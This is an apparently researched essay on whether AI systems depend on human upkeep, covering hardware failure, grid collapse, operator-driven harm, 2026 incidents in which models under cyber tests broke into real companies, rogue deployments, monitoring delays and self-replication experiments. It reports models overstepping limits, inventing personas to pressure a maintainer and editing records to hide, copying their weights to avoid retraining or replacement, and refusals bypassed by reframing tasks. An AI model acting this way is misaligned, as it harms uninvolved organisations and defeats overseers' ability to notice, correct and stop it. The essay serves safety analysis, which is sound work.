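Staff can fix some GPU faults without replacing the chip. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois. Resetting the chip or rebooting the server cleared many of them. The chips can also swap a faulty row of memory for a spare one, and staff replace chips that keep running out of spares. But someone has to notice the fault, and one memory error persisted for 17 days because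 no monitoring system triggered a reset. Operators also take machines out of service for running slowly or as a precaution, so *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) warns against treating every removal as a hardware defect.

But GPUs are only part of a server. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates between 2 and 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Those rates are much higher than either of Meta's GPU rates.

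If failures come at a constant rate *f* and nobody repairs anything, the number of machines left after *t* years is

N(*t*) = N₀ · e^(−*ft*),

where N₀ is the number at the start. The table treats every fault as permanent and assumes that power and cooling somehow continue.

| Source of the failure rate | *f* per year | Left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's newer GPU figures | 0.033 | 97% | 85% | 72% |
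| Meta's Llama 3 GPU figures | 0.11 | 90% | 58% | 33% |
| IBM's lower hardware figure | 0.24 | 79% | 30% | 9% |
| IBM's upper hardware figure | 0.60 | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |

The two GPU rows probably exaggerate early losses, since a reboot would revive many of the chips. Later losses could be worse than the formula predicts because old hardware tends to fail more often. The IBM rows are closer to what would happen to complete servers, although a repairer could combine the working parts of two broken ones.

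Data centres still need people, even though Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in those 54 days. Much of the automation works by swapping faulty servers for spares, so once the spares are gone, every failure makes the cluster smaller.

Failures disrupt training most because one broken chip can halt thousands of others. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to restart, leaving only 44 percent of the time for useful work. Their method raises that share to 80 percent by letting the rest of the cluster continue while one part recovers. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and if one copy stops, another can keep working. An AI that only had to stay in operation could therefore tolerate losses that would severely disrupt the training of its successor.

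People also cause faults. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 92 percent of respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages, most often because staff failed to follow procedures. A data centre without staff would avoid these mistakes, but nobody would be there to fix faults with other causes.

Operators already have trouble finding enough technicians. Half of the technician jobs at American data centres stay advertised for over a month, according to Hale (2026) in *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies*. As staff retire over the next decade, companies may also find that nobody wrote down how their jobs were done. Cawley (2026) illustrates this problem with the line "Well, Michael used to do that..." in *Almost a quarter of data center staff could retire*.

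### Where replacement chips come from

A technician can quickly replace a GPU if there is a spare, but making one requires a large part of the world's industry. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says self-sufficient AI would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into sheets of silicon and etch them into chips.

Each stage of chipmaking has only a few leading suppliers, spread across several countries, and they rely on specialised machines and very pure chemicals. Much of the skill is unwritten, and engineers learn it by working alongside people who already have it. Rivals with plenty of money and access to the published science have found it hard to copy. A very capable AI could perhaps rediscover what the engineers know, but it would have to experiment on real equipment, which takes time and requires people or robots to do the physical work.

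Supply chains can cause problems even when everyone is at work. Donnellan and colleagues describe a worldwide shortage of generators, transformers and other electrical equipment for data centres. Some owners have bought second-hand equipment or used suppliers with no track record in the industry, which apparently caused several failures.

### What would fail first

Together, the estimates for each layer give a rough timeline that starts when all human work stops, with no warning and no robots ready to take over.

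| Time since work stopped | What fails | What could still run |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Coal plants shut down, blackouts spread, and most of the grid goes dark | Data centres with generators, and some isolated power plants |
| Days 2 to 4 | Diesel tanks run dry, gas pipelines lose pressure, and most communications stop | A few hydroelectric or nuclear plants, and solar sites with batteries |
| Weeks to months | The remaining large plants shut down, and small faults accumulate | Scattered solar and wind sites that can work without the grid |
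| Years | Inverters, batteries and servers wear out, with no new ones to replace them | Whatever something or someone has managed to repair |

Electricity fails first by a wide margin. At the Llama 3 fault rate, 99.9 percent of the GPUs would still work when the backup diesel ran out on the fourth day. Fix's "few seconds" is right only for a data centre that loses power and has no backup. A data centre that lost only its staff might run for days. Lack of repairs would take months or years to matter, and the chip factories could close without affecting any AI that week.

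Una also considers a slower disaster, in which operators have time to prepare and some survive. Una estimates that a small fraction of the people who now run the grid could then keep a few data centres powered for much longer. They could split the grid into islands, cut off whole districts and ignore alarms that would normally shut down a plant. Coal plants had 45 to 60 days of fuel on hand and could stretch it to six months or more by running at lower power. Nuclear plants might last a year or more before refuelling, and hydroelectric plants could run until an essential part wore out.

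### Solar panels and two robots

The timeline assumes that nothing takes over people's work. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses scenarios in which an AI becomes superintelligent very quickly and needs hardly any compute. Some readers of the post argued over whether a capable AI could manage with very little.

One participant in the discussion imagined that every human suddenly died, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on one chip powered by a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also repair each other and build more robots from scavenged parts. Solar cells last about 30 years, and GPUs reportedly last for decades if they stay cool and free of dust. There are usable GPUs in ordinary houses and many more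 in data centres. The robots need not be very good, since students have built $20,000 robots that can vacuum and cook a meal.

The opponent thought that the robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months, mainly because the power stations would fail and the AI would lose electricity within two weeks. That is a fair description of the grid, but the scenario included a solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need it. Home solar systems often switch off when the grid does, but a resourceful electrician could get around this with car batteries and wire. The opponent then conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, although "painfully and slowly" (typo corrected).

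I think the solar side had the stronger argument on power. National Geographic also expects that a well-designed microgrid, a small local network with its own solar or wind power and storage, could keep running with little human control. Getting enough power is a bigger difficulty. A 400-watt panel might average 80 watts over day and night, while a data-centre GPU can draw 700 watts, so running one continuously takes about nine panels plus batteries. Today's leading models need many such GPUs. The scenario is much more plausible if a future AI can think as well as von Neumann on a single scavenged chip, but the opponent expected the first really powerful systems to need far more compute.

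The participants also disagreed about making new chips. Modern factories print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines ever built. The solar side suggested drawing the patterns with an electron beam instead, which gives finer detail with simpler equipment but is extremely slow. An AI with decades to work might fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of these slow machines, which no human company would do. People optimised the existing supply chain for cost, so its complexity does not prove that chips must be that hard to make.

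That is a good argument against treating today's supply chain as the minimum, but nobody has shown how small the minimum is. The beam draws only the pattern, and a chip also needs pure silicon, chemicals and many other steps. The robots might not get that far either. Another sceptic suspected that each robot built from salvaged parts would be less reliable and less precise than the one that built it, and that the work would wear out the original. With only one or two robots, a single accident could end the project. These doubts are about an improvised pair of robots, and whether better robots could replace the workers is a separate question.

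### Who would have to stop working

The events in the timeline all happen because people stop working. An AI that killed everyone would cause them itself, so it would have a reason to wait until it no longer needed people. In any lesser conflict, most of these workers would still be alive and have their own reasons to go to work. Grid operators keep the power on for hospitals and homes as well as data centres, and a technician can replace a disk without knowing what the server is doing.

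People could cut off a particular data centre without stopping anything else, if they knew which one and those in charge agreed. Withdrawing labour from the whole system would be a poor way to stop an AI, because homes and water pumps would lose electricity on the first day, while a data centre with full diesel tanks could keep running until the third or fourth.

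## Harm done from machines that people run willingly

An AI does not need to keep power stations running if its owner pays for its upkeep, which owners do as long as they find the system useful. A dangerous system could therefore stay in its owner's data centre and do damage over the internet. The owner might intend the damage or be unaware of it.

### Operators who want the harm

An AI trying to seize power by itself would need skill in fields such as hacking, science and persuasion. It would also need to plan over long periods and understand what it could gain from power over people. If a person supplies the plan and the understanding, the machine needs only the skill. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, had no goals or strategy of its own. The people behind it spent years gathering intelligence and working out how to reach the target.

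An intelligence agency could use a far more capable AI in the same way. The AI would break into foreign government networks or manipulate public opinion, while its operators decided when to act, when to lie low and how to respond to countermeasures. The agency would pay for the electricity and protect the data centre, which answers Fix's question about what an AI eats for breakfast. Harm can also occur without malice, when an institution gives a system more access than it can supervise, or explains away early warnings because the system is doing valuable work.

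Every powerful technology is dangerous in the wrong hands, but one thing AI adds is breadth. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which only destroys, a single AI system might help with hacking, propaganda and laboratory work. Anyone who has its weights can also copy it almost for free. But depending on people has drawbacks for an attacker. One person can direct only so many systems, and conspirators have to exchange messages and move money, which leaves evidence for investigators to follow.

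The argument is stronger for severe harm than for extinction, since people who use AI to gain power generally want to stay alive. A dictatorship that relied on AI would not be an AI takeover either, because a human would be in charge, but everyone else might lose control of their future just as completely. It is less clear whether that loss would be permanent, since dictators die and their successors quarrel.

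Ordinary criminals already use AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attack that Google's investigators traced to a suspected attacker who was after money. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then assembled a team of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. In under six hours, the agents compromised thousands of credentials, such as passwords and access keys. They dealt with technical problems without an operator, so one person can direct more than before.

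The company that runs the machines may not be the one that wants to cause harm. Most people who use a coding chatbot use it on its developer's servers. If a customer used the chatbot for such a theft, the developer would be paying for the power and repairs without knowing what the customer was doing. If it reviewed the account the next morning, the theft would already be complete.

### Tests that reached real companies

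In several incidents in 2026, nobody wanted the harm. Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it can hack, often with a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. They usually run these tests without the filters that stop customers from misusing a model. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of their closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The news prompted Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI that makes the Claude models, to search its own records.

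Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found three separate exercises in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

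All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts did not limit where the models could look.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, it attacked the real company instead, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one firm's application, then stopped when it worked out that the firm was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

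Claude Mythos 5 made the most effort. It planned to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, because it expected its fictional target to install the package. It needed an email address to open an account, and most email services required a phone number. It tried to get money for a number by using payment credentials and looking for cryptocurrency, but got none. It then found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen real systems installed the package during the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company and leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's database.

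At first Anthropic thought these incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the models. After further experiments, it changed its mind and found two faults in the models themselves. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

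Experiments on Mythos 5 bear on what an indifferent machine does. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified it as real in about 1 percent of cases. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent, as often as without them. Adding a line stating outright that the server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 percent of replays it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

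Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise. Jaeger and Harvey would expect this, but the lack of such goals did not protect the companies whose systems the models entered. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) quotes the security executive Kok Tin Gan making much the same point, that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the method should not be surprised when it oversteps.

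Other companies had similar trouble. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in an outside service. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular that accidentally gave the model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a person familiar with the matter, who said it had also changed the victim's internal systems. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a news report saying Google had confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular.

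The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, saw similar behaviour in its own test, which suggests that one tester's mistakes don't explain all of this. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge, with seven models and with internet access that the testers had deliberately allowed. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

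In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

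AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The agents kept trying when the task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But some agents with proper instructions behaved the same way. Testers had not thought it necessary to tell the agents to leave real people alone, and no system monitored the test as it ran. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and says it can't yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. It has since scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

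These conditions were unusual because the models had been told to hack something and their normal safeguards were off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on a publicly available model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

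### What the models did not have to find

None of these models had to obtain electricity, chips, cooling or repairs. The testers supplied these to find out what the models could do. They also supplied the network connection, by accident in Anthropic's and Meta's tests and deliberately in AISI's.

Anthropic's runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The longest would have fitted within the 48 hours of backup diesel at a typical data centre, and was far too short for hardware wear to matter. Mythos 5 tried to buy only one thing, a phone number, and succeeded without it.

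The incidents partly support Grace's point that an AI needs access to human society and that people can refuse it. The agents relied on email providers, code repositories and other services that people maintain, and the worst of AISI's cases failed because a human maintainer refused. But the agents could use those services without anyone employing, paying or trusting them. Most of the services are open to anyone who fills in a form, and closing them to AI agents would also inconvenience the people they were built for.

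### Unauthorised deployments inside AI companies

The models in these tests were doing jobs people had given them, on machines assigned to those jobs. An agent might also use its owner's machines for a job the owner never approved. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, calls this a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

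METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

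In a video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about the study, Wiblin explains that developers give agents limited compute for each task and reward them in training for appearing to finish it. Taking extra compute would make an agent more likely to succeed, a motive that has nothing to do with staying alive. This is a small-scale case of the instrumental reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom described. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their instructions or deceived people, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

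The deployment Wiblin describes would have enough compute for about one copy of a leading model. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses in its monitoring estimated that the company would catch a misbehaving model within days, or at most weeks, because achieving anything significant takes many actions and each one might give it away. Staff could then reverse most of what it had done. Agents are good at tasks they can solve by trial and error but much worse at judging what people will notice, and a single mistake can expose the whole operation.

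METR's finding concerns a rogue deployment that a company could remove. The agents' poor judgement limits such a deployment, but upkeep does not, because the company would already be powering and repairing the machines it runs on. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, as agents improve.

### How late the owners noticed

Fix would reply that this kind of harm is limited because the owner can always stop the machine. That is true of every case above. No model prevented anyone from switching it off, and none did damage close to the scale of a disaster. But an owner has to notice that something is wrong before stopping the machine, and in 2026 noticing often took far longer than the attack itself.

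| Incident | When it took place | When the model's operator noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August |
| Anthropic's other three incidents | April at the earliest | 23 to 24 July |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19 July |
| Agents in AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July |

AISI did best. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers and ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the agents had already been active for up to three days, so nearly all the delay came before anyone knew about the problem.

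Anthropic did not shut down the model in any of its four incidents, because the runs had already ended when it read the transcripts. One model stopped by itself, and the Mythos 5 session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. PyPI's security systems had removed the first package. Two of the three organisations affected by the incidents disclosed in July had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

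OpenAI intervened early but then resumed testing the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's teams saw agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed an internal service, and security staff closed one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the service. The leaders handling that problem did not understand what the agents had been doing, so the tests resumed. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and had working Hugging Face credentials two days later. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to break into Hugging Face, but the company restarted the machines because it wanted the test results.

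Faster detection would strengthen Fix's reply. Anthropic says that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, and AISI is building real-time monitoring for tests. Such monitoring helps an owner who wants to prevent harm, but when the operator is the attacker, somebody else has to find the machine and have the authority to shut it down.

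### What switching off leaves behind

Stopping a model prevents its next action, but the effects of earlier ones may remain. A company can easily replace stolen passwords and, if it has good backups, restore deleted records, but it cannot make stolen data private again. Malicious code that has already reached other computers keeps running there even after the model that wrote it is stopped. In AISI's test, one agent left behind accounts that the next could still use.

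Physical harm is harder to reverse. If an AI disabled a chemical plant's safety systems and the plant exploded, cutting power to the data centre afterwards would not undo the damage. An engineered pathogen would keep spreading from person to person without any computer. Someone who had gained office by using an AI to rig an election or blackmail a general would still hold it after the AI was gone. If the model had copied its weights elsewhere before its owner noticed, switching it off would stop only one of the copies.

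## Copying itself to other machines

If a model copies itself to somebody else's computer, the model's owner can no longer stop it by switching off one machine. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes autonomous replication and adaptation as a model deploying and spreading itself without human control. Fix dismissed this possibility in a footnote because people could still turn off any data centres the program took over. Researchers have since tested how much of the process AI agents can carry out. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, tried parts of it on cheap television boxes.

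### The stages of replication

To replicate, an agent has to obtain a file of weights, reach a machine that can hold them, get the model running there and keep it running.

An agent that runs on an open-weight model can download the model's weights to another machine. Copying a closed model such as Claude or GPT is much harder. The agent's commands may run on a customer's computer, but the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. To copy them, the agent would have to break into those servers or already be working inside the developer's systems.

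The agent can get access to a new machine by renting it or breaking into it. It then needs software compatible with the machine's chips and a harness, which is the program that connects a model to its tools and passes it instructions. To persist, the copy must survive restarts and avoid deletion.

Failure at any stage stops the process. If an agent succeeds at each of the four stages 80 percent of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes all four in 41 percent of attempts (0.8⁴).

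METR tested the ability of AI agents to replicate in a 2023 report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. It built four simple agents from the language models of the time and gave them 12 tasks that involved acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new problems. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published a larger test called RepliBench, with 86 tasks. One task requires an agent to put copies of itself on a network of machines, then checks whether a copy can do the same. The institute tested seven leading models and found that they were good at obtaining compute, including navigating cloud providers' websites, but struggled to install copies on the machines and keep access to them. It concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat, and cautioned that a model could pass every task and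 still be unable to combine them.

The models were already succeeding at many of the tasks involved in self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The paper also cites later figures from the institute, which put measured replication ability at 5 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2025.

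### Breaking in and installing a copy

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested hacking and copying together. They put an agent on one simulated machine and a web application with a planted security flaw on another, and gave both machines GPUs. In a single prompt, they told the agent to break into the second machine and install a working model and its harness there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

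Open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because they had no access to their weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results measure how well they can install a model on a machine they have hacked, which is most of the work of replication.

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

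| Model | Runs | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

Claude models' success rate at replication rose from 6 percent to 81 percent between releases nine months apart. Most of the gain came after the hacking step, since Opus 4 already took control of the target every time. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights, while Opus 4.5 moved them but rarely got the model to answer. Opus 4.6 was much better at installing software, an ordinary skill that customers want in a coding agent. A developer would therefore find it hard to hold back this part of replication without making its product worse.

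OpenAI's models improved too. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, but GPT-5.4 did in 33 percent of runs. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download and run on a single GPU, also succeeded in 33 percent of runs.

Counting refusals as failures would lower some of these rates considerably. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and replicated in 7 percent of all runs. But refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could often get around them by calling the task a hacking contest or a safety test. The owner of an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse.

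A copy is more dangerous if it can make further copies. Air and colleagues saved the state of machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, then used them to attack new targets. Excluding refusals by the model, 9 percent of runs succeeded at this second step and 6 percent at the third. They also set up four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Starting from one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from the first machine to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time. The researchers stopped the experiment there, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

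The researchers made this easier than it would be on the internet. The prompt named the target, which had one simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection. The applications also stored login details for the whole machine where an intruder could find them, which real applications seldom do. Each target had a suitable GPU, which few machines on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck would probably be finding machines with both a GPU and an exploitable flaw.

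OpenAI and Anthropic once listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that required safeguards. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI has since moved it to a research category that does not delay releases, and that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists it among the capabilities that trigger a particular level of protection.

### The Toronto worm

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Such worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by fixing the flaws they exploit.

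*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a different attack for each machine. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built the worm and released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, for seven days each time. The network imitated a company's, with Linux and Windows machines and small internet-connected devices. The worm started on one additional machine, with no information about the others.

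On average, the worm correctly identified flaws on 31.3 machines, gained administrator access to 23.1 and installed itself on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The original worm's copies were the first generation, their copies were the second, and so on. The runs reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most.

The worm relied more on repeated attempts than on skill. Only 44 percent of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. In most failures, it chose the right approach but wrote bad attack code. Other copies then tried again. If attempts were independent, three of them would have an 82 percent chance (1 − 0.56³) of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because some machines are harder to exploit than others, and the spread slowed once mainly difficult ones remained.

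The researchers also planted flaws that had become public after the model was trained. The worm used public advisories about these flaws to gain full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Repairing a known flaw would therefore protect a company only if the repair came before the worm read the advisory.

On its own, the model kept making errors when setting up software on an unfamiliar machine, much as Claude Opus 4 had trouble with installation in Palisade's test. The researchers gave it tools built for packaging and launching copies of itself, and it then installed itself on 88 percent of the machines it had taken over.

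Guan and colleagues call the worm "self-sustaining" because it can run its model on GPUs it seizes. A copy on a machine without a GPU sends its queries to a machine that has one. In the week-long runs, though, the model ran on a shared pool of laboratory GPUs that stood in for stolen hardware, because the researchers had only 30 GPUs for all their simulated networks. In separate tests of seizure, the worm got its model running and launched a new copy on a GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

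Even with stolen GPUs, the worm would sustain itself only in a narrow sense. It would get processing time without its creator's help, but the owners of the infected machines would still pay for the electricity and replace broken parts.

### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman directly address Fix's footnote with their experiments. They argue that people would struggle to stop a program running on household gadgets such as smart ovens, because unplugging one would leave the program running on the others.

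One obstacle is that these devices differ widely in their chips and software. The researchers asked a small open-weight model to get a language model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. The small model had nine billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, while some leading models may have more than five trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, adds that notes from earlier copies helped later ones. The success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The copies could pass on what they had learned without any change to their weights.

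Memory is another obstacle. Zhou and Freeman bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each. Each box has only 4 gigabytes of memory, so they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across all 15. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes, and an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to find, enter and set up its next host would take about three days.

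That is only an illustration, but Zhou and Freeman also expect such a program to take days to double its numbers. With a doubling time of *T* days, growing from one device to *N* takes

*t* = *T* · log₂ *N*.

A program that starts on one device and doubles its number of copies every three days would reach two million devices in about nine weeks, assuming that it never runs short of vulnerable devices and that nobody removes it from any. The WannaCry worm spread faster, infecting hundreds of thousands of machines in days. A slow start would give defenders time to react if they noticed the program.

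In another experiment, the researchers connected eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and planted an AI worm on one of them. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested completed the whole process.

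However, GLM-5.2 installed a model with eight billion parameters, not a copy of itself, as 华尔街见闻 also reports. The devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, which gave directions from a separate server, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Shutting down that server would have stopped the spread, because small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

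Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on success in the real world because each device had an open port that required no login. An agent that had to get past a password or find a software flaw would presumably succeed less often. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Zhou and Freeman's summary: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026.

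Saxton ran an even smaller model, with one billion parameters, at home on a cheap computer with as much memory as one of the television boxes. Saxton allowed it to control three devices, but it tried to switch on a fourth, a garage light that did not exist. A model that weak would be poor at hacking, so a replicator on household devices would probably have to spread a larger model over several of them, as Zhou and Freeman did, and run more slowly.

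Even a very large network of such devices would have little computing power. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' estimate for a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, the size of Kimwolf, which infected more than two million. Working in groups of 15, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but their combined computing power would equal only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. Meta used more than 16,000 GPUs to train Llama 3. The botnet could send many messages or keep looking for new victims, but it could not train a leading model and would run one that large extremely slowly, if at all.

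### Copying without instructions

In all these experiments, researchers told the agents to spread. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected to the Anthropic study partly because the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs and the programs had explicit orders to spread.

This matters a great deal if the danger is an AI that escapes of its own accord, but not if it is a person who releases a worm on purpose, since that person can give the same order. Air and colleagues distinguish an AI's ability to replicate (capability) from its tendency to try (propensity), and their experiment measures only capability.

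There is some evidence on whether models will try to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 study by Zhang and others that gave agents access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software can start and stop copies of a program as demand changes. More than half of the models tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure. In tests of this kind, nobody tells the agent to make copies, but it may be managing servers under heavy load or may learn that it faces shutdown.

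Starting more copies is often the right way to handle heavy load, and an agent that does so may just be doing its job badly or overdoing it. The copies also stay on the operator's machines, where the operator can delete them. But an agent threatened with termination has a reason to copy itself that is unrelated to load. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task has no need to resist shutdown if a copy elsewhere will finish it, so it could make one and then let people switch it off.

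Other experiments gave models a reason to copy themselves elsewhere. Air and colleagues describe one by Greenblatt and others in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. In test scenarios, the model copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. In a study by Meinke and others, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a new model would replace them.

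These results come from situations that researchers designed to provoke such behaviour. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, even as the models became much more capable of it. It seems that recent models do not try to replicate unprompted, but that some will if a task or a threat gives them a reason.

### What security experts doubt

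Many objections to the tests concern the targets. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares the environments in Palisade's test to "soft jelly". Kurtzer makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's devices, saying that the researchers "engineered" the experiment to succeed and that it still didn't support their headline.

The Toronto study partly addresses this. Its worm had to explore the network itself, and the machines had many kinds of flaws that attackers exploit in real companies. But every machine had at least one such flaw, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether the worm could find a few weak machines in a well-protected network. Anthropic's later study does not help here, because its devices were easier to enter than Palisade's.

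Better evidence comes from the incidents earlier in 2026 in which models under test broke into real companies that had not prepared for them. But those models were looking for hidden text or credentials, so almost any poorly secured system might have been enough. A model trying to copy itself needs a machine that is both poorly secured and powerful enough to run it. None of these tests measured how often an agent could find such a machine on the open internet.

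Size is another objection. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that copying a whole model is quite unlike copying a traditional worm, which is a small program. The size of a weights file in gigabytes is roughly

*S* = *P* × *b* ÷ 8,

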